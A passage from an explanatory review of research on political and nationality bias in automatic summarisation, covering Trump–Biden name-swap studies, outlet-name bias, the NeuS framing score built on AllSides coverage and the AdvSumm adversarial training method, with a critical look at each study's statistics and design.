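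AI Forensics argues that Apple's model is large enough to count as general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, and that its reach could even make it a model with "systemic risk". The first claim is plausible. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of $10^{23}$ computing operations in training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word pieces in the training text, and then by six. Apple trained its 2025 server model on 14 trillion of these. If it used as many for the smaller model, the total would be

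$$6\times(3\times10^9)\times(1.4\times10^{13})\approx2.5\times10^{23}.$$

That is about one-fortieth of the $10^{25}$ operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users, so Apple's reach would matter.

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Only providers whose models carry systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A digest of press coverage by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) mentions possible duties of transparency and bias mitigation, but the duty to mitigate bias would probably depend on the model being designated as a systemic risk. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which Deman (2026) discusses in *Algorithmic Bias and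 Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, cover uses such as recruitment but do not obviously cover ordinary message summaries.

Apple has not signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. AI Forensics says the company benefits from a two-year transition period. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. Models released later get no such delay, so Apple's position depends partly on whether AFM 3 Core is legally a new model or an update of an old one.

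## Trump and Biden exchanged in the same article

Counterfactual tests can swap politicians as well as nationalities or genders. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) replaced Donald Trump's name with Joe Biden's in some news articles, did the reverse in others, and compared the summaries. Three abstractive models generally used Trump's name less than Biden's. They also used the title "Vice President" more with Biden's name, even in articles from his first year as president. These differences are poor evidence of political slant, partly because an article about Trump usually becomes false when Biden's name replaces his.

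### Making the pairs

The 2020 and 2021 articles came from the NOW corpus, a collection of online news. About 63% of those that mentioned any US politician mentioned Trump, Biden or both. Zhou and Tan used articles of up to 5,000 words that named only one of the two men, 157,648 for Trump and 85,952 for Biden. They replaced his name with the other man's wherever it appeared and changed nothing else. They left out articles that named both because the swap could have produced nonsense, such as Biden beating Biden in an election. They also made versions with Barack Obama and George W. Bush to check whether the results depended on one pair of names.

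They tested one extractive summariser, PreSumm, and three abstractive ones, PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet. All four date from 2019 or 2020, so the results apply to an earlier generation of software. The abstractive models were trained to summarise on CNN/Daily Mail articles published between 2007 and 2015. Obama was president for most of that period, with Biden as his vice president, and Trump had never held office.

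The first comparison used a similarity score,

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $T$ is the total number of words in the two summaries and $M$ is the number that match. Two 50-word summaries with 40 matching words would score 0.8. PreSumm's pairs were the most alike, since it can only pick different sentences, and ProphetNet's were the least alike. Zhou and Tan then counted the politician's name, the title "Vice President" and the word "administration", and divided each count by the length of the summary.

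### How often each man was named

When Biden's name replaced Trump's, all four programs used the new name more often than they had used the original. For the three abstractive models, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below $10^{-20}$. When Trump's name replaced Biden's, PEGASUS and BART used the new name less often, again with a probability below $10^{-20}$, and PreSumm showed no significant change.

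Such tiny probabilities say little about the size of the effect, and the paper gives only the direction of each difference and a range for its p-value. (The sizes are in the code that Zhou and Tan released.) In a paired t-test,

$$t=d\sqrt{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the average difference, measured in standard deviations of the differences. A p-value of $10^{-20}$ requires a $t$ of about 9.3. With 157,648 pairs, a $d$ of 0.024 is enough. The real effect may be much larger than that, but the p-value would look just as impressive if it weren't.

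Zhou and Tan interpret the result as inclusion bias, meaning that the summaries play down Trump's presence. However, they counted only names, so a summary that calls him "the president" scores lower than one that calls him "Trump". Their vocabulary comparison suggests that this affected the result, since all three abstractive models used the word "president" more when the article named Trump, in both directions of the swap. Trump may have appeared in the summaries about as often as Biden, but under his title.

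The swap also affected which journalists' names the models added to the summaries. ProphetNet named the commentator Sally Kohn in more of the summaries about Trump and David Frum in more of those about Biden, whichever man the original article had named. Zhou and Tan checked that journalists' names like these appeared neither in the article nor among its authors. Steen and Markert later found that models also wrongly credited CNN contributors, including Frum, in their tests of gender bias.

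### "Vice President" and "administration"

All four programs used "Vice President" more when Biden's name replaced Trump's, in articles from both 2020 and 2021. Some of the clearest errors came from unaltered articles. PEGASUS called Biden "Vice President-elect" in its summary of a report about preparations for his inauguration. In another summary, "Vice President Joe Biden" reads out the poem that Amanda Gorman wrote for the ceremony.

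These errors resemble the ones in Ladhak and colleagues' biographies, where an association with a name overrode the information in the text. Here the association was out of date. A model trained on more recent news should make this particular mistake less often, but any model's associations can become outdated when somebody changes jobs.

The abstractive models also used "administration" more when Biden's name replaced Trump's. When Trump's name replaced Biden's, they used it less in articles from 2021, but not in those from 2020, before there was a Biden administration. In the 2021 articles, PreSumm instead used the word more with Trump's name.

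Zhou and Tan suggest that the abstractive models represented Trump more as an individual and less as part of the US government. A simpler explanation may be that the training articles date from 2007 to 2015, which included the Bush administration and the Obama administration, in which Biden served, but not the Trump administration. That would also explain why all three models used the word "administration" more for Bush than for Trump in the altered articles from 2020.

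### Articles centred on one man

Zhou and Tan compared the vocabulary of the quarter of articles with the most similar summaries and the quarter with the least similar ones. They used a different cut-off for PreSumm because its summaries were so often identical. The original politician's name was the word most strongly associated with dissimilar summaries. "Impeachment" was also associated with them for Trump, and "infrastructure" for Biden. Words such as "county", "police" and "coronavirus" were more typical of articles whose summaries hardly changed.

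The paper concludes that the models' different representations of the two men show up when one of them is the focus of the article. Any swap would produce some of this effect. Changing a name that appears 20 times alters the text far more than changing one that appears once, and an article on impeachment contains many more statements that are true of only one man. The paper doesn't separate these effects from differences in how the models represent each politician.

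Zhou and Tan repeated the comparisons on articles that named the politician at least three times (77,131 for Trump and 33,105 for Biden). The abstractive models again named Trump less, and PreSumm now did so in both directions. This shows that the result holds for articles about the two men, but it doesn't show how much larger the difference gets.

### Articles that the swap made false

Exchanging the names of presidents almost always contradicts something a model has learned, while exchanging ordinary names in a biography or a news report rarely does. In one altered article, the 78-year-old Donald Trump is about to take office with Kamala Harris, having lost his wife and baby daughter in a car accident in 1972. In others, Biden faces a second impeachment trial, and a woman joins Trump's Senate staff in the 1970s. A model may summarise such a text differently because it is implausible, regardless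 of what the model has learned about either party.

Zhou and Tan did not remove the articles that became false when Trump and Biden were exchanged. Adding Obama and Bush doesn't solve the problem, because substituting their names also makes the articles false. Splitting the articles by year accounts for Biden's change of office, but not for the other differences between Trump's and Biden's lives.

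The most useful safeguard is that they made the swap in both directions. Let $\delta$ be the effect on some count of having Biden's name rather than Trump's. Let $c_1$ be the effect of making a Trump article false, and $c_2$ the effect of making a Biden article false. The two measured changes are then

$$\Delta_{T\to B}=\delta+c_1,\qquad \Delta_{B\to T}=-\delta+c_2.$$

If the names made no difference and false statements had the same effect on both sets of articles, the two changes would be equal. For PEGASUS and BART, the name count rose when the names were swapped in one direction and fell when they were swapped in the other, so a general effect of false statements can't explain the difference.

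But $c_1$ and $c_2$ may not be equal. Most of the Trump articles describe a sitting president, and many of the Biden articles describe a candidate. When Biden's name replaced Trump's in a report that Snapchat had banned President Trump, PEGASUS's summary referred to "Vice President Joe Biden's Snapchat account". Correcting the title may also have led it to use the full name. Subtracting one change from the other and halving the result gives $\delta+(c_1-c_2)/2$, so any difference between the two kinds of falsehood remains in the estimate.

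A better remedy is to choose texts that stay plausible after the swap. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) kept only sentences that could take any politician's name without becoming false or ungrammatical. They would reject a sentence containing "US President Donald Trump". This left 450 sentences, each in a male and a female version. Whole articles that pass the same test are much harder to find.

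*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) keeps the text fixed and changes its supposed author. The texts are posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Placeholders replace campaign slogans and the names of politicians and parties so that these don't reveal the real author, though a post can still sound wrong for its supposed one. The researchers also asked the model 20 times about each leader and about three control names, two of them invented, to find out what information it already had.

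Current models may also detect a clumsy swap. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) exchanged country labels in accounts of historical events that people in those countries remember differently. The swap sometimes made the models more biased, but in other cases they detected that the labels didn't fit. Averaging the two kinds of answer would give a number that is hard to interpret.

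### Party or person?

Even a perfect swap of Trump and Biden would not isolate the effect of party, because the two men also differ in the offices they have held, how much journalists have written about them, and what they are famous for. Zhou and Tan use "bias" to mean a significant difference in how the summaries represent the politicians, and they reject the interpretation that the summaries are "anti-Trump/anti-conservative".

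The results for Obama and Bush support this caution, because a preference for Democrats would not produce the pattern found in either model. BART named Bush most often, followed by Biden, Obama and Trump, which puts the two Republicans at opposite ends. ProphetNet named both Obama and Bush more often than Biden.

Being named more often is not necessarily an advantage. In summarizing an article about hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment for Covid-19, PreSumm included a sentence attacking Biden's "quackery" when the article named him, but left the same sentence out when it named Trump. Similarly, for an article on deaths in federal prisons, PEGASUS added an accusation of "callous indifference" only to the Biden summary. But BART's summary of a column on the Capitol riot blamed Trump in the original version and left out the personal blame when Biden's name replaced his.

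These are isolated examples, and the counts of emotional words are also mixed. In a longer version of the paper, Zhou and Tan report that when Biden replaced Trump, PreSumm used more positive and more negative words, BART used more positive words, and PEGASUS used more negative words. Some models also used more verbs such as "claim" with Biden's name, though the count doesn't show whether Biden made the claim or someone else made it about him. A slant towards Biden should have produced a more consistent pattern.

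A test needs many politicians on each side to separate the effect of party from that of the person. Elbouanani and colleagues put 1,319 politicians' names into each of 450 sentences and asked seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. They repeated this in six languages and collected nearly 25 million ratings. The models rated the same sentences more positively when the name belonged to a left, centre-left or centrist politician, and more negatively when it belonged to a right or far-right one. Larger models had stronger biases. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones made the ratings less variable and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

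This is much better evidence of a political lean than a comparison of two presidents, but it is about how models rate sentences. A summariser doesn't have to judge whether a sentence is favourable to the person it describes, so it could have the same associations and still report accurately what that person did.

### Swaps on newer models

The closest recent test of summaries swaps publishers instead of politicians. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same article under the names of nine outlets, such as The Guardian and Fox News. AllSides, which rates the politics of news publishers, places three of the outlets on the left, three in the centre and three on the right.

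They used 450 articles for the summaries, with 150 from each political group. They kept the instructions short, then used software to find the people and organisations in each summary and classify the sentiment towards them. The outlet's name subtly changed the mix of positive, negative and neutral mentions.

The detailed numbers come from a related task, in which the models rated 4,500 articles as left (−1), centre (0) or right (1), with and without an outlet's name. Park and Kim calculate two scores from 0 to 1. Sensitivity, $AS$, is the average size of the change in rating. Agreement, $AC$, is how often the change fits the outlet's politics, and for a centrist outlet any average change of up to 0.3 fits. They combine the two as

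$$SIPS=\sqrt{\frac{AS^2+AC^2}{2}}.$$

| Model | Sensitivity | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 |

Park and Kim treat a combined score near 0 as little or no response to the outlet, but an unbiased model that ignored the outlet completely would score 0.24. Its ratings would never change, which is correct for the three centrist outlets, so its agreement would be one third. GPT-4.1's score of 0.421 is well above 0.24, but less than twice as high.

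The models' ratings also shifted in response to the names of outlets that do not exist. When Park and Kim built names from parts of real ones, Qwen's average rating moved 0.28 to the left for names meant to sound left-wing and 0.45 to the right for names meant to sound right-wing. The wording of a name can therefore shift a rating even when the outlet has no reputation.

Other recent swap studies also involve judgements or predictions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributes real Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions to different parties and asks models how they would vote. Party names lowered the models' support for motions more strongly and consistently than they raised it. According to the University of Zurich news release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, models also judged identical texts differently depending on the supposed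 author, with a strong bias against supposedly Chinese authors.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tests summaries without swapping anyone, which avoids creating false statements. It measures how closely summaries of European Parliament debates match what speakers from each party group said. Models neglected some speakers because of their place in the debate, so the researchers had to account for speaking order before they could measure partisanship. With the method the paper calls flat summarisation, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 ignored too many speakers for the researchers to identify any significant bias between party groups. Even after accounting for speaking order, a difference between groups may not be political, because the speeches differ from party to party and some may be easier to summarise.

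## Neutral summaries of left, right and centre reports

Researchers can also measure slant without swapping names, by comparing a summary with a neutral account of the same event. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write one neutral summary from three news reports, one each from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing outlet. They scored how emotive the summary's wording was. This score detects loaded language, but it can rate a one-sided summary as more neutral than a balanced one.

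### The reports and the reference texts

The material comes from AllSides, the company that rates the politics of news outlets. For many events it puts three reports side by side and adds a short summary of its own. Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 of these sets, mostly about American politics, and used AllSides' summaries as the neutral reference texts. They kept 1,188 sets for testing. (The paper gives 2,276 for training, probably a misprint for 2,376, since the total is otherwise 100 short.)

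The headlines show two kinds of framing bias. When Donald Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, the right-wing headline added his administration's "corruption concerns" and a complaint about a media "frenzy". Lee and colleagues call this informational bias, because the extra material changes the reader's impression. Lexical bias comes from word choice. After a fatal shooting in Portland, one outlet's headline used the words "suspect" and "protester", while another's used "gunman" and "victim".

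According to AllSides (2026), the reference texts are written by a small team whose members identify as left, right or centre. Its house style avoids terms linked to one camp, such as "illegal" or "undocumented" immigrants, and uses "unauthorized immigrants" instead. That is a reasonable compromise, but other editors would make different ones, and in NeuS, this team's choices define what counts as neutral. Gable and Brechter (2025) explain in *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI* that editors now sometimes revise an AI draft. NeuS is too old to be affected, but with a newer dataset built the same way, researchers would partly be comparing AI summaries with other AI summaries.

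### Putting an outlet's rating on an article

AllSides rates outlets from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). Scores between −1 and +1 count as Center, and scores of 3 or more in either direction count as Left or Right, with "Lean" categories in between. Reviewers from the left, centre and right each score the outlet. AllSides averages the scores within each group and then averages the three results, so a larger group has no more influence than a smaller one. It also surveys readers from across the political spectrum and usually combines the two methods. A review's weight falls to 55% after 15 months and 10% after two years.

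An outlet's rating can change sharply, which is a problem for anyone who labels old articles. AllSides (2026) moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left after six reviewers read 15 of its headlines and seven of its articles in December 2025. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) applies current ratings to articles going back to 2010, because its researchers could not get the earlier ratings. That method would now label an article from The Bulwark's Lean Right period as left-wing.

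An outlet's rating also hides differences between its articles. Partisan outlets often republish Reuters and Associated Press stories word for word, as *It's All Relative* (2023) points out, so the same text could be labelled "left" on one site and "right" on another. A Center rating means only that an outlet doesn't predictably tilt one way, according to AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019), so the outlet's articles aren't necessarily neutral.

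Estimates of how often the outlet's label is wrong for an article vary widely. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, found a mismatch in only 3.11% of 34,737 articles, but both sets of labels came from AllSides, so they may not be independent. In Park, Mergerson and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, coders trained in journalism judged articles without knowing the source and agreed with the outlet's label more than 95% of the time. That figure excludes the 104 of 907 articles that the coders found neutral. If all of those came from left or right outlets, agreement would be nearer 84%.

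Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) are much more pessimistic in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*. Park and colleagues report that more than half of that study's 460 articles on gun policy and immigration did not match their outlet's leaning. Members of the public, rather than experts, provided the labels, and an outlet may lean differently on these two topics than it does in general.

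A classifier trained on outlet labels may learn to recognise each outlet's style instead of political slant, so Baly and colleagues tested theirs on outlets absent from its training data.

These errors do less harm in NeuS because neither the model nor the score uses the labels. The labels only determine which reports go into a set. If the "left" report is really a neutral agency story, the model has less slant to remove.

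### Scoring the emotive words

The score uses the lexicon from *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018). Valence is how positive a word is, and arousal is how active or agitated it is rather than calm. Raters saw four words at a time and chose the highest and lowest in valence or arousal. A word's score is the share of times they chose it as highest minus the share of times they chose it as lowest, rescaled from 0 to 1. "Love" has a valence of 1.000 and "toxic" 0.008. "Homicide" has an arousal of 0.973 and "napping" 0.046.

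A report of a homicide can hardly avoid the word, however neutral it is. Lee and colleagues therefore ignore every word in the summary that also appears in the reference text. Among the remaining words, they keep those with a valence $v$ above 0.65 or below 0.35 and add up their arousal $a$:

$$A_+=\sum_{v(w)>0.65}a(w),\qquad A_-=\sum_{v(w)<0.35}a(w),\qquad A=A_++A_-.$$

They average the results over all the test sets, and a lower score is better.

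Suppose that the reference headline for the Eastbrook story is "Council votes to close two day centres, saving £400,000", and that two programs write these instead:

- Cruel council votes to attack vulnerable
- Responsible council votes to protect taxpayers

"Council", "votes" and "to" drop out because they are in the reference. Here are invented scores for the other words:

| Word | Valence | Arousal | Counts towards |
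|---|---|---|---|
| cruel | 0.05 | 0.80 | $A_-$ |
| attack | 0.10 | 0.90 | $A_-$ |
| vulnerable | 0.30 | 0.50 | $A_-$ |
| responsible | 0.85 | 0.40 | $A_+$ |
| protect | 0.80 | 0.50 | $A_+$ |
| taxpayers | 0.50 | 0.45 | neither |

The first headline scores 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.20, all of it negative. The second scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, all of it positive. Both headlines take a side, but the first looks more than twice as biased because its words have higher arousal scores. In the real lexicon, valence and arousal have a mild negative correlation (−0.27), so slanted praise may often score lower than slanted criticism.

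*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) expands the list to about 55,000 words and phrases and changes the scale to run from −1 to 1. Anyone who uses it for this score has to convert the numbers back to the old scale first. Otherwise calm words will have negative arousal values, which lower the total and make a summary look less biased.

### The check against human judgement

Lee and colleagues asked people which of two summaries of the same event was more biased "toward one side or the other side". Three graduate students from outside the United States, who reported no leaning in American politics, judged each of the 50 pairs. In 80% of pairs, the majority chose the summary with the higher score. With 50 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 67% to 89%, so the score is clearly better than chance but could still be wrong in up to a third of comparisons.

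The question did not cover which side a summary favoured, so the result does not show the direction of any bias. The students had also just read a definition of framing bias with examples, several about loaded words. This may have drawn their attention to the feature that the score measures.

### Title first, then article

The NeuS model is based on the observation that a headline usually contains the article's frame in miniature. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BART on the three reports, each with its title, in random order. They trained it to write a neutral title $T$ and then a neutral summary $S$. Because BART writes one word at a time, the title becomes part of what it uses to write the summary:

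$$p(T,S\mid X)=p(T\mid X)\,p(S\mid X,T),$$

where $X$ is the three reports. If the title is neutral, the summary should be more likely to follow the same frame.

They compared this model with an ordinary version of BART fine-tuned on the AllSides data and with four summarisers not trained on it. In the table, ROUGE-1 recall is the percentage of the reference's words that appear in the summary. FeQA measures whether questions get the same answers from the summary as from the source text, so a higher figure should mean fewer hallucinations.

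| Text | $A_+$ | $A_-$ | $A$ | ROUGE-1 recall | FeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source reports | 6.76 | 3.64 | 10.40 | 56.6 | – |
| LexRank (extractive) | 3.02 | 1.74 | 4.76 | 39.1 | 53.4 |
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 2.09 | 1.23 | 3.32 | 35.6 | 58.0 |
| PEGASUS, Multi-News | 5.12 | 2.39 | 7.51 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| BART, Multi-News | 5.94 | 2.66 | 8.61 | 35.8 | 21.1 |
| BART, AllSides | 1.86 | 1.00 | 2.85 | 35.1 | 58.5 |
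| BART, AllSides, title first | 1.69 | 0.83 | 2.53 | 36.1 | 46.0 |

Writing the title first gave the lowest framing score, but the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was small and came from a single training run. FeQA fell by more than 12 points. ROUGE-1 recall rose by one point, but the ROUGE-1 score that also penalises surplus words fell from 36.8 to 35.5.

In one example, the reports covered a request by Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee for documents from 81 people and organisations close to Trump. The ordinary fine-tuned model copied a sentence from the right-wing report that called the earlier Russia investigation "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The title-first model described the request neutrally but wrongly attributed it to the Intelligence Committee.

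The two models trained on Multi-News, a collection for summarising several articles at once, had the highest framing scores and the most hallucinations. In a story about Trump criticising a BuzzFeed report, one summary added the words "dishonest" and "fake news" and invented a quotation in which he accused the media of making him look as if he had something to hide. Another summary wrongly described George W. Bush as Paul Ryan's chief of staff. Lee and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can add political slant as well as factual errors. This seems right for the BuzzFeed story, but the score alone can't show how much slant the hallucinations added, because these models also wrote long summaries.

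### What the framing score misses

The score adds up arousal without dividing by the length of the text. For a story about Trump's tax returns, PEGASUS wrote about 190 words and the ordinary fine-tuned model wrote 19. A summary ten times as long will usually contain more words that add to the score, even if its tone is the same. Length must also explain some of the fall from 10.40 for the source reports to between 2 and 5 for the better summarisers. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to the selection of facts that the reports share, and this may have contributed. An average per word would help separate the two effects.

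The score also ignores context. The raters who built the lexicon judged each word in isolation, so "close" counts as emotive even in "people and entities close to President Trump", an example from the NeuS paper. Emotive words also count the same when the summary attributes them to someone. With the invented scores above, and assuming the other words are neutral, "Labour councillors called the vote an attack on the vulnerable" scores 1.40. Adding "and Conservative councillors called it responsible" raises this to 1.80, so the balanced sentence gets the worse score unless the reference uses the same words.

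The score does not penalise omissions. "Council votes to close two day centres" scores zero even though it leaves out the saving, and an empty summary would also score zero. The score is therefore only meaningful alongside a measure of content such as ROUGE. When Gupta and colleagues used training to lower the score, their lowest result came from a setting in which ROUGE-1 had collapsed to 14.5.

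Finally, the positive and negative totals measure tone, not political direction. Calling the Conservatives cruel and calling Labour reckless both add to the negative total. A model that slanted every summary to the left could therefore get the same score as one that slanted half to the left and half to the right.

### Similarity to left and right coverage

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, used three-sided coverage in a way that does give a direction. They took 1,018 events from another AllSides collection, each with a left, a centre and a right report. Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini) summarised only the centre report, with instructions to be neutral. An embedding model then turned each summary, and the left and right reports, into lists of numbers. The difference in similarity,

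$$D=\cos(\text{summary},\text{right report})-\cos(\text{summary},\text{left report}),$$

is positive when the summary is closer to the right-wing coverage.

Most summaries were about equally similar to both sides. Gemini's were closer to the right than the other models' were, by an average of 0.003 to 0.005. The other three did not differ significantly from one another. Gemini's gap is statistically significant but tiny. The published effect sizes imply that the difference between two models typically varied by about 0.04 from one event to the next, roughly ten times the average gap. (The paper also discusses whether the summaries most similar to both sides lean left or right, but it contradicts itself on the answer.)

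The comparison between models is the strongest part of the design. All four summarised the same reports, and Zhang and colleagues compared the summaries with the same left and right articles, so any peculiarities of those articles affected every model. A consistent gap between models must come from their summaries. The gap need not be political, though, because the similarity of two whole texts can depend on their facts, length and style as well as their point of view. If the right-wing reports tended to be plainer, for instance, a model that writes plainly could score as leaning right.

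It is harder to say whether any one model leans left or right, because a $D$ of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose the Conservative-leaning report on Eastbrook gives the £400,000 saving and the Labour-leaning one leaves it out. A good summary should include the saving, which would probably bring it closer to the Conservative-leaning report. A summary can also resemble a report because it quotes the report's main claim to reject it.

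The centre report may already be closer to one side, in which case a faithful summary will be too. A better test would also calculate $D$ for the centre report and subtract it from the summary's, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. If the centre report scored 0.02 and the summary 0.03, only 0.01 of the summary's score would come from summarising. Some of that 0.01 could still come from shortening the text, so the test would also need summaries by people or by a simple extractive program for comparison.

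## One training method tried on both kinds of bias

A summariser that gives a footballer a different nationality because his name has changed overreacts to a small difference in the source text. Gupta and colleagues treat slanted political wording as a similar weakness, and their training method, AdvSumm, aims to make models less sensitive to small differences of any kind. In BART, it cut wrong nationalities by about two thirds and the score for emotive wording by more than half. However, the summaries also matched the reference summaries less closely, and some of the improvement may have come from the summaries containing less information.

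### How the training works

Adversarial training comes from research on image recognition. A tiny change to a picture, chosen to mislead a program as much as possible, can make the program misclassify it with high confidence. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training examples and teaches the program to give the right answer anyway. This is easy with pictures because they consist of numbers, which can change very slightly, whereas a word like "Pham" can't be moved slightly toward "Smith".

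Gupta and colleagues therefore make the changes inside the model. BART has an encoder, which turns the source text into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the summary from those numbers. Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that is higher when the model considers the reference summary less probable. For each training example, AdvSumm works like this:

1. The encoder turns the source text $x$ into a set of numbers, $e_x$.
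2. The decoder predicts the reference summary from $e_x$, and the program computes the loss $L$.
3. For each number in $e_x$, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
4. The program moves every number by a small step $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction.
5. The decoder predicts the same reference summary from the altered numbers, and the program adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the new loss.

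The formula for the fourth step is

$$e'_x=e_x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_x}\right),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

Suppose the encoding has only two numbers, 0.40 and −0.20, and the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as each number rises) is 2.0 for the first and −0.5 for the second. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the first number rises to 0.41 and the second falls to −0.21. The loss increases by about $0.01\times2.0+0.01\times0.5=0.025$. Raising both numbers by 0.01 would have increased it by only 0.015. The effect is tiny here, but BART uses 1,024 numbers for each word or word piece, so an article's encoding can contain hundreds of thousands of them, and the small increases in loss add up.

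This method needs no lists of names, countries or partisan words, but it also can't distinguish differences that should be ignored from differences that matter. Changing "from France" to "from Japan" in a biography is also a small edit, and the summary should change with it. A model trained to be robust to small changes might miss that one. Testers could check for this by changing the stated nationality but not the name. Gupta and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the method's effects on other aspects of faithfulness.

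They also did not measure how far a new name moves the encoding. If it moves the encoding much more than $\epsilon$, or in a different direction, the training may reduce errors for a reason other than the one they propose.

### Fewer wrong nationalities

Gupta and colleagues used XSum's BBC articles to fine-tune BART and Flan-T5, a version of Google's T5 trained to follow instructions. They then tested both on Wiki-Nationality, the collection of biographies with exchanged names. For comparison, they trained another version of BART with back-translation, which paraphrases each article by translating it into German and back. This doubled the number of training examples but left the reference summaries unchanged.

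| Model | Asian names | European names | African names | American names | Overall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.41% | 7.55% | 0.92% | 0.84% | 5.61% | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 8.69% | 4.75% | 1.32% | 1.08% | 3.96% | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 4.42% | 1.96% | 0.27% | 0.40% | 1.76% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.39% | 0.57% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.76% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 2.33% | 0.38% | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.72% | 37.86 |

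AdvSumm lowered BART's error rate in all four regions, while back-translation slightly raised the rates for African and American names. Asian names still caused the most errors, at 2.3 times the European rate, up from 1.8 times before AdvSumm. The method therefore reduced errors without making them more even across regions. AdvSumm also slightly raised the rate for a few pairs of countries, including Vietnam and the United States.

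Switching from BART to Flan-T5 helped more than adding AdvSumm to BART. Ordinary Flan-T5 had less than half the error rate of BART with AdvSumm and almost the same ROUGE-1. Adding AdvSumm to Flan-T5 lowered its ROUGE-1 by two points and barely reduced its error rate. A developer choosing among these five models to limit nationality errors would have little reason to use AdvSumm.

A model can also lower the error rate by not mentioning nationality, because the rate is the share of all summaries that give a wrong nationality. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 summaries state a nationality and six of those (15%) are wrong, an error rate of 6%. If further training makes it state a nationality in only 12 summaries, and it still gets 15% of them wrong, the rate falls to 1.8%. That drop is close to the improvement in BART, but the model would be no more accurate when it stated a nationality. ROUGE-1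 wouldn't reveal the omissions, because Gupta and colleagues measured it on BBC articles rather than on the biographies.

AdvSumm trains the model to reproduce XSum's reference summaries even when the encoding of the article is distorted. Those summaries often contain facts that the article lacks, so this training should not discourage the model from adding facts. The errors may instead have fallen because the model left more out, became more cautious, copied more of the article's wording or wrote vaguer summaries. Counting how many summaries state any nationality, and measuring how much wording they copy, would help to decide between these explanations.

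### A lower starting point than in 2023

Before applying any remedy, Gupta and colleagues found that BART had an error rate of 13.4% for Asian names. Ladhak and colleagues had found 27.1% with the same kind of model, training collection and test. Gupta and colleagues' rates for the other regions were also lower, by 42% to 75%.

The two papers define an error differently, but that can't explain the drop. Ladhak and colleagues counted only summaries that gave the nationality associated with the new name. Gupta and colleagues say they counted any nationality that differs from the one in the text, which should produce more errors.

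Sampling is also an unlikely explanation, because Gupta and colleagues probably tested almost the same set as Ladhak and colleagues. Ladhak and colleagues' grid has 14 countries, which makes 182 combinations of a text from one country and a name from another. At 400 texts per combination, the total is 72,800, and Gupta and colleagues used 71,763.

That leaves the model and its settings. Ladhak and colleagues downloaded a version of BART that someone else had fine-tuned on XSum, while Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their own. The two versions may also have used different settings for generating summaries, such as the maximum length. If these ordinary differences are the cause, they changed the Asian rate about as much as adapters did in 2023. Gupta and colleagues report one result for each method, without a margin of error. The fall from 13.4% to 4.4% is probably too large to be chance variation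 in training, but repeated runs would show how large a fall to expect.

The overall rates in the two papers are even harder to compare because they seem to be averaged differently. Ladhak and colleagues averaged across countries, which gives Asia and Europe more weight because they have more countries in the test. Gupta and colleagues seem to have averaged the four regional rates, though this would make the first figure in their table 5.68% rather than 5.61%. Averaging the regional rates would lower the 2023 figure from 12.9% to 11.7%.

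### Less emotive wording or less text?

For framing bias, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the AllSides collection and used Lee and colleagues' arousal score, which adds up the emotive words in a summary that do not appear in the reference.

| Model | Arousal score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART, back-translation | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.92 | 43.01 |
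| Flan-T5 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
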